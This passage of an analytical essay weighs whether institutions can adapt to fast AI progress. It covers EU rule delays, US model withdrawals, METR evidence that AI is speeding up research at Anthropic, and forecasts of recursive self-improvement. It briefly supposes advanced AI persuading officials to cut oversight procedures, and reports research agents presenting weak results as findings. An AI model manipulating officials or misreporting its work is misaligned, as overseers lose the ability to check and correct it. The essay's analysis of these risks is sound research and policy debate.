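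The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and in establishing the national authorities that would supervise them. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents the independent firms that check products, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities. The firms can't start work under the act until a national authority exists to approve them. By June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities, according to Forkast.

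Politicians took three years and three months to turn the proposal into law. If the new date holds, applying that law to stand-alone high-risk systems will take another three years and four months. Faster legislation would therefore have addressed only about half the delay. The rest came from finding staff, writing standards and approving inspectors, and AI's rapid progress explains little of it.

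Postponing the rules also lets more systems escape them. Under the European Union regulation, a company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. This resembles the problem Collingridge described, because every extra month gives firms time to install systems that are then hard to change. It may matter less for AI than for machinery, because developers often update AI systems, which can end the exemption.

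The same regulation weakened one of the act's more adaptive provisions. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Lawmakers wanted to spare small firms the cost of compliance, but those firms' employees may be the least likely to get training any other way.

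Lawmakers moved faster to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They added the ban during the negotiations over the postponement, and it began to apply in December 2026, about a year after the Commission's proposal. The harm was obvious, and few people would defend such systems in public. However, many countries were late in setting up the authorities that have to enforce the ban.

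The postponement also affects Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they named the AI Act among the regulations that slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. Some of that restraint will be missing until the end of 2027, though older rules on medical devices and other products still apply. They also mentioned a credible concern that such rules were already onerous enough to cause "runaway bureaucracy", so they might see some benefit in the delay.

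### Fast action in the United States

President Trump took a different route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave three agencies 60 days to design classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models. Under the framework, developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order expressly does not create a licensing system, and Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

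The Commerce Department already had authority to limit what companies may supply to foreigners, through export controls. On 12 June it used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5 "chaotic", and *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) describes the controls as unprecedented.

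Later in June, OpenAI agreed under government pressure to release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted. The company said it did not want this to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The journalist Timothy Lee titled an article about the result *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

The government acted on Anthropic's models within two weeks of their release but had published no criteria for doing so. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still found it unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.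 Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to the military use of its models. Outsiders cannot confirm or rule this out without published criteria.

Other officials turned to much older laws. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. It was using a power Congress gave it in 1938 to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

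Using an existing law avoids the years it takes to pass a new one, but investigators have to fit new facts into it. The FTC can demand documents within weeks, but proving that a company's safety promises misled customers is harder. California has an advantage over Marchant and Stevens's imagined nanotube victim, because METR and OpenAI have already traced what the agents did. The dispute will probably be about what OpenAI should have foreseen. Claims Journal reported in November that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had gone further in a separate suit, asking a San Francisco court to block development of the most advanced models. They want the court to act as a precaution, though courts normally act after harm has occurred.

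| Response | Starting point | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules for AI in products | Proposal, April 2021 | Apply from August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk AI | Proposal, April 2021 | Apply from December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU postponement of those rules | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| California's suit over the Hugging Face attack | Attack, July 2026 | Suit filed, November 2026 | 4 months |
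| US framework for testing models | Order, June 2026 | Reportedly finished, August 2026 | 2 months |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Release, June 2026 | Withdrawn, 12 June 2026 | Under 2 weeks |

The comparison is rough, because filing a suit only starts a case and a secret framework may not be in use. Still, the fast responses came from bodies that already had staff and legal powers, while the slow ones needed many governments to agree and then create new bodies.

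### A promise is not yet a capacity

Signing a commitment can also be quick. On 29 September 2026 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

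An auditor who starts in December may have no agreed minimum standard to check against for the first month. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may get lenient ones, so since 2002 a separate American board has inspected the auditors of public companies. AI companies could hire their auditors on time and still have no comparable rules or inspections.

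A commitment becomes workable when specific people have the skill, money, access and legal power to do the job, and have done it at least once, even if only in an exercise. The accord does not yet meet that standard, but its deadlines make progress easy to check. By February, outsiders can ask who is on each safety team, who the auditors are and what they have examined.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks voluntary reports from AI companies are not enough. Arnold wants the government to require companies to report incidents, and wants officials to be able to investigate serious ones and see how companies use AI internally. The government would also need to have responders in place before the next major incident. Most of these proposals would expand the government's capacity, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to make the reporting compulsory.

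Britain's newest commitment is at an earlier stage. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) describes him as wanting Britain "in the driving seat". Business Quarter reports that he has also indicated that a British AI bill should wait for international principles. An agreement among countries as different as the United States, China and India may have to be vague, and each country would still need its own staff to carry it out.

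The Institute for Government, a London think tank, focuses more on preparation at home. In December it published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*. In another paper, it argues that resilience and readiness must be central to the government's response, alongside regulation. For example, it doubts that either detection software or regulation will keep up with forged videos, and recommends teaching people of all ages to evaluate what AI produces. Schools could start doing this before the G20 agrees on anything, but their teachers would need training first.

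A government can take a long time to build the capacity to assess AI models. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and at first the institute had trouble getting access to models before their release. It can now tell ministers how dangerous a model is, but it has no general power to make a company withdraw one.

### Does weak government undermine the case for resilience?

Kapoor and Narayanan's strategy depends on the kind of government action that has been slowest. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they admit that the American state is bad at getting many bodies to cooperate, which resilience requires. They blame a steady growth in procedure and decades of accumulating "veto points", stages at which somebody can block a decision. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate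 support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

A critic could argue that a modest strategy that is likely to be carried out is better than an ambitious one that is unlikely to be ready in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full resilience programme would prevent 60% of the harm from AI-assisted attacks but has only a one in five chance of being ready in time, while restrictions on models would prevent 20% and have a four in five chance of taking effect. On average, the restrictions would prevent 16% of the harm and the resilience programme 12%.

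Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments should learn to make policy better, even though this is hard, because they will need the skill for every later technology and for democracy in general. They also point out that cheaper training could defeat restrictions, which would reduce the benefit of restrictions in the example. If harm is steady for five years and restrictions work only in the first, restrictions would prevent an average of about 3% of the harm, while the resilience programme would still prevent 12%. The critic's argument becomes stronger again if the worst attack is likely to come in that first year.

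Kapoor and Narayanan also object to how governments impose restrictions. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They had rated a rumoured order on voluntary testing as fairly mild. But the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, ten days after Trump signed the June order, fits all three parts of their definition fairly well.

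Normal lawmaking can also correct a bad first idea, though slowly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress took about four years to pass a narrower version, which applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime and was better for chemists and teachers.

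Restrictions also need capable government. Officials have to test models, decide which are dangerous and explain their decisions, and the Commerce Department's intervention in June suggests they were not ready to do this well. Europe's missing authorities have also delayed its restrictions. Weak state capacity is therefore an argument against any demanding AI policy, although it hurts resilience more because resilience involves more organisations.

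Efforts to build resilience are useful even when they only partly succeed. Mozilla can repair Firefox without waiting for Congress, and one well-run state can protect its own hospitals. Schools and small water companies are less likely to benefit, because they often need public money or a legal requirement before they improve their defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan give good reasons for wanting a more capable American government, but they do not explain how to get one before dangerous capabilities spread. Their view that adaptation matters more than the technology can survive this omission, since weak institutions may still decide the outcome. But the omission makes their general optimism harder to share, at least for the United States.

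### How mathematicians coped with a sudden shock

A profession can change its own norms without waiting for a legislature, and mathematics had to do so quickly in 2026. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, issued a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI could now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the goal of understanding it.

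Ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

Proof checking adapted better than any other part of mathematics. Human referees can take months or years over a difficult proof, and no team of them could have read 17 million lines. But volunteers had been building Lean's library of mathematics since 2017. Although few of them can have expected to need it for this, the library was ready before the emergency.

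Disclosure habits also changed quickly. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. The other half presumably includes both authors who used no AI and authors who used it without saying so, in unknown proportions. Some disclosures are very frank. In the neighbouring field of theoretical computer science, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that the main ideas of their paper on connecting networks cheaply were "entirely generated by AI", and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

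Mathematicians and AI companies have not agreed on who gets credit for work done with AI. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, Quanta reports. The journals Nature and Science ruled in January 2023 that an AI program could not be an author, partly because it can't take responsibility for the work. This rule was easier to accept when AI contributed little. Universities use authorship to decide whom to hire and promote, so any new rule would help some careers and harm others.

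The medallists' main concern is also unresolved. A computer can confirm that a theorem is true without helping anybody see why. Someone posted a much shorter version of the Riemann proof five days after the first, but at 76,000 lines it is still far longer than most mathematicians will read. The declaration evidently did not stop companies from attempting famous problems.

The companies' response shows a general limit of professional norms, which don't bind people outside the profession. Mathematicians who hide their use of AI risk their reputation among colleagues, and most of them care about that. AI companies answer mainly to investors and customers, and criminals don't answer to anyone. Binding these groups requires laws, which take longer to establish.

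Mathematics is also unusually easy to adapt. The profession is small, its members can start disclosing their use of AI whenever they like, and a mistaken proof rarely injures anyone. Programmers share some of these advantages, since computers can check part of their work. Doctors have fewer of them, because a hospital may need years of patients' results to learn whether a new use of AI is safe, and patients suffer if the hospital's first rules are wrong.

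## What if AI progress is too fast to adapt to?

If AI improves fast enough, a hospital that needs several years of patients' results to write good rules for AI will be writing them for systems nobody uses any more. Some critics of the case for adaptation think almost every institution will soon have this problem. They expect AI to take over AI research, after which progress would be too fast for even well-run legislatures, companies and professions to adapt to.

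### How AI could speed up its own development

Recursive self-improvement begins when an AI company uses its current model to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so its staff finish the next model sooner. That model is better at research, so it speeds up work on the one after it. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

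Whether AI progress becomes too fast to adapt to depends on how much each model speeds up work on the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into three stages. A more capable model must first provide much more useful research labour. That labour must then increase the total research effort, which also depends on how many chips are available for experiments. Finally, the extra effort must produce a still more capable model, even though researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries. Weakness at any stage can stop the loop from accelerating.

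As an invented example, suppose a company takes 12 months to improve its AI by a given amount. If each further equal improvement takes 70% as long as the last, the next three take about eight, six and four months, and even an endless series would fit into 40 months. If each takes 10% longer than the last, the company makes only three improvements in those 40 months. A fairly small difference in how much each model helps build the next can therefore separate a fast takeoff from a gradual slowdown. Limits on chips and electricity would end any real series, but AI could be far above human ability by then.

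AI progress could be too fast to adapt to even without a sudden jump. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they expected automation to increase gradually rather than in "a singular, discontinuous moment". The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, replied that its own model has no discontinuities either, and that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

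### Why speed would defeat adaptation

The case for adaptation assumes a long series of steps between a new capability and its effects. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have focused on the slowest adopters. Hospitals and courts are cautious, but the boldest users determine how quickly AI has effects, and the project's scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, understand the technology better than anyone, and can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. By the time the resulting systems need the rest of the economy, those systems may be able to remove some of the obstacles themselves, for example by persuading officials to cut procedures.

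The project also disputes the limits on the speed of AI progress that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from self-driving cars. Those cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so development was slow because the software needed so much data. An AI system that could learn from as little experience as a teenager does would not need two decades.

This reply is good on learning to drive but weaker on proving that a car is safe. About 1.1 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a company would need roughly 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. Learning faster does not shorten that test. But a fleet of 10,000 taxis, each covering 40,000 miles a year, could finish it in about eight months, so the remaining delay is much shorter than two decades.

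William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological change within a decade. They ask readers to imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in ten years, while people still thought and made decisions at their usual speed. On that timescale, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come about eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. If Congress took ten years to pass a law, a century's worth of new technology would arrive in the meantime.

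The worry is that governments could be overwhelmed even if they could manage each invention on its own. They would face new weapons, new forms of surveillance and large shifts in economic power at the same time, with no more ministers, judges or time than before. Climate researchers would call this shortage a soft limit to adaptation. Each decision would also matter more, because whoever gained an advantage early might be able to keep it.

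Toner, who proposed the adaptation buffer, concedes that very fast progress could make it too short. Suppose researchers can give a clear warning once models are within three doublings of a dangerous level of skill, and open-weight models lag the frontier by six months. Defenders then have 27 months before open-weight models reach that level if skill doubles every seven months, but only about 17 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Faster progress also makes several threats more likely to arrive together.

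This objection mostly doesn't apply to preparations that a society finishes in advance. A stockpile of masks bought in 2026 protects people from an airborne disease in 2028 no matter how quickly AI advances in between. But such preparations work only against threats that somebody has foreseen, and a century of technological progress in a decade would bring many unforeseen ones.

### How far AI moves while officials write a rule

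The speed of AI progress is usually measured using the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

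If a response takes *T* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) before the response takes effect.

| Time the response takes | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months (the EU's postponement of its AI rules) | 2 times | 5 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 100 times |
| 79 months (the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI) | 2,500 times | 4 million times |

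Public models can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. After 24 months at the slower rate, they could complete tasks that take about seven weeks of full-time work, an elevenfold increase. After 24 months at the faster rate, they could complete tasks that take about 16 months of full-time work. Officials would then have to finish in a little over 12 months, instead of 24, to face only an elevenfold increase.

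The trend cannot be extended as far as the figure of four million, because that would mean tasks that take one person more than 50,000 years, which nobody could test. Over shorter periods, the calculation could also underestimate growth. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about 1,400 times in 24 months.

### Why longer tasks do not mean more harm

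Harm from AI tends to rise in steps, as models cross the thresholds for particular attacks, rather than in proportion to their horizons. Suppose a skilled person needs 20 hours to break into a certain water company. A model with a five-hour horizon will usually fail, and one with a 40-hour horizon will often succeed. Extending the horizon another hundredfold, to 4,000 hours, adds little to the danger for this company, although it may make other attacks possible. Many long tasks are also harmless.

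Defenders can also raise the thresholds. If better passwords and separate networks made the same break-in take ten times as long, the company would gain about 23 months with a doubling time of seven months, or 12 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The faster pace roughly halves the time gained, but these defences are still worth having. A defence that closes the route entirely lasts much longer.

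The time horizon is an imperfect measure even of capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more generally that no existing measure has equal units, as a thermometer does. Without such a scale, researchers can say that a particular measurement is improving exponentially, but they cannot strictly say the same of AI itself.

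It is also difficult to measure how long tasks take people. As of its January update, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for such uncertainties in a reanalysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less reliable, because one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This supports using the doubling time to compare speeds, as the table does, but not relying heavily on a specific horizon such as 27 hours.

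Companies' records of real work suggest a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with the predictions of METR's trend for the same models at an 80% success rate. The predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. Unlike most test tasks, real tasks tend to have vague goals and missing information. A legislature would thus have more time to respond to the systems people use than the table suggests, though an attacker can choose tasks with a clear measure of success.

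### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal test scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

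The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the main estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

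Confirmation bias does not seem to fully explain METR's findings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's safeguards may have lagged behind its models. The company has set an early warning threshold for the automation of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If a company struggles to tell when its models cross a threshold it set, a regulator with less information will find it harder.

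A small experiment supports the idea that newer models speed up some research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot on a single task where a computer could measure success directly.

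Anthropic's figures for its own use of AI rose much more steeply. The company estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It also reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed in September. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Progress may slow before then, because companies usually automate the easiest work first. The 26% estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

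OpenAI published a different kind of record on 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It tracks pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from the data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI thinks many further advances could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. The record is good evidence of a speedup, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed to it, and better prediction of code need not mean an equal improvement in research.

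Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually strong results of a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International calls Google DeepMind's chief, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains.

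The two statements might be compatible if Kavukcuoglu meant only that AI helps build its successors, which is true of any AI company whose programmers use it. Progress may also have changed between October and late November. For now, the October report is stronger evidence because it included measurements. Together with METR's study, it suggests that by autumn 2026 AI was speeding up research considerably in at least one leading company, though this had not yet been demonstrated across the industry.

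### Research that a computer cannot mark

Nearly all of this evidence concerns work with a clear measure of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work without one. Each of the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, was given to an AI agent. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed its work.

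The agents' two papers were both rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions close to those the human researchers chose. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course afterwards. They also misjudged their resources, finishing with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When an AI reviewer criticised the design of a study, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning it.

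The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with a program called OpenClaw, which let the model act as an agent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's Codex program and saw nearly all the same failures. They published the results in August, and both companies have released stronger models since, so the results describe AI as of mid-2026. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Fable 5.

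Later evidence suggests that the weakness persisted into the autumn. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own topics and produced five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers at or just below the standard of a specialist workshop, below that of a main conference, and low on novelty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI in METR's November update, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

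If this weakness lasts, AI could do most of the labour in a laboratory while people still decided what was worth trying, so the pace would depend on them. But a company might not need AI with good taste in research questions, because it could let thousands of agents try mediocre ideas and keep whatever improved a measurable score. The Riemann proof that Lean's community certified in November shows how much AI can achieve when a computer can check the answer, and a computer can also check much of the work of improving AI.

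### Forecasts that keep moving

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's study in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones working without AI. They calculated from METR's figures that AI is already speeding up progress by 1.7 times, which puts reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

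Their dates have moved in both directions. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast a lesser milestone, an AI coder so good that a company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using it. The table also includes forecasts for strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the most able people.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
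| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Three authors of *AI 2027* | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 |
| November 2025 | The same three, in Asterisk | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
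| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | Full automation of work | Median of 2040 |

The milestones differ, so the rows do not form a single trend, but the same people moved their dates back by two to four years and then sharply forward within about a year. It is to their credit that they respond to evidence, but a government shouldn't plan around a single year. They also doubt their methods. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to a fully automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

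Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, said in a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November that there was about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. A one in five chance within about two years is high for something that could overwhelm most institutions, so even a government that believed Erdil would have reason to prepare for a fast takeoff.

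The AI Futures Project uses the early days of COVID-19 to make a similar argument, that uncertainty about a danger isn't a reason to act as though the danger were absent. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, one that extrapolated the curve of cases in Wuhan and one that pointed out how rarely the world changes so quickly. The second camp's reasoning is usually right, but following it that month meant waiting until it was too late. The project acknowledges that other scares, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

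### What would still take time

Even automated researchers have to wait for experiments. Suppose running experiments takes 40% of a project's time, and thinking, coding and writing take the rest. If AI makes that other work three times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the speed-up Lifland and colleagues infer for Anthropic. But if AI made the other work instantaneous, the project would still go only 2.5 times as fast. So the present speed-up could come from a process that is already near its maximum speed or from one that can still get much faster.

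The 40% figure is invented, and AI could reduce it by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, since the pace of research has already roughly doubled without a shortage of computing. He still thinks computing could plausibly become a limit later, especially if important new methods work only at very large scale. He therefore changed his mind a good deal about how soon AI might automate AI research, but only moderately about whether an explosion would follow.

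Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different doubt, about whether more AI research leads to more new ideas. They noted in 2025 that the number of AI papers had been doubling in under two years, but that much of the field works on the same few ideas. Studies of other fields suggest that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention when there are more papers. Automated researchers trained on those papers might focus even more narrowly. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible risk but sees no sign of it in the pace of progress so far.

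The limits are harder to remove outside the laboratory. Doctors have to follow patients over time to see what a new drug does, and an economic policy has to run for years before anyone can judge it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the knowledge AI would need to surpass human knowledge can come only from such experiments, and that societies will not and should not let companies run them as fast as they like. AI systems might learn more than people do from existing data, including hundreds of millions of conversations with users, but that data doesn't include the ten-year effects of a drug nobody has taken.

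Their most general reply is that their argument rests on deployment being slow, so it holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in July that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The argument is persuasive about jobs, but less so about misuse or AI companies that deploy models internally.

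Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He said he takes that possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it. The condition makes his position more honest but also narrower, because the fast-takeoff objection is that such a discontinuity, or progress fast enough to have the same effect, is close.

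### Where the two sides disagree

*AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* have more in common than their titles suggest. In a joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025, both sides accepted that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all. They also agreed that AI could soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, making them useless. Both sides therefore have little reason to change their minds when AI beats another benchmark.

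Both sides expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025, with AI unable to discover new science independently. The mathematical and computer science results of autumn 2026 cast doubt on the prediction about science, although people chose the problems and guided some of the work. The *AI 2027* team has since moved its expectations forward, while Kapoor and colleagues still held in November that human and organisational change would set the pace.

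Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about whether a company can build strong AGI mostly inside its own data centres. They regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so developing it would require long experience in real workplaces, gained at the speed of those workplaces. *AI 2027* predicts that automated research inside the company will be enough. If so, society would lose most of the time it relies on to adapt. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the outside world would keep slowing AI down, and people could adjust as each stage arrives.

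Several observations would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Agents might regularly pass tests like the one by Kirgis and colleagues, on many papers and with sceptical reviewers. A model might do well in an unfamiliar role, such as running a company's accounts department, without months of learning on the job. Research might keep accelerating at a company whose computing power had stopped growing, which would suggest that AI's labour alone was driving the loop.

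*AI 2027* would need revising if AI does most of the research labour at leading companies by the end of 2027 and progress is still only about twice as fast as before. Slow growth in the length of real tasks that models complete at OpenAI and Google would also be evidence against its forecast, as would models still failing to choose good research questions. Readers can also simply compare the forecast for 2027 with what happens that year, provided nobody deliberately slows development first.

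Most of these observations depend on information that AI companies keep private. Both sides said in their joint statement that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and called for the public to be told quickly about the latest capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly, which will help, but outsiders can run such tests only on models they can use. Companies' unreleased models are often more capable, and a takeoff would begin with those.

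## Can AI itself help society adapt faster?

Regulators, hospitals and software companies in 2028 may have the AI of 2028, but calculations of how far AI will advance while officials write a rule usually assume that the officials work at today's speed. Supporters of adaptation therefore answer the fast-takeoff objection by arguing that the progress that creates new dangers also speeds up the response to them. The strength of this argument depends on who gets the new tools and which parts of the response were slow.

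### Bringing protective technologies forward

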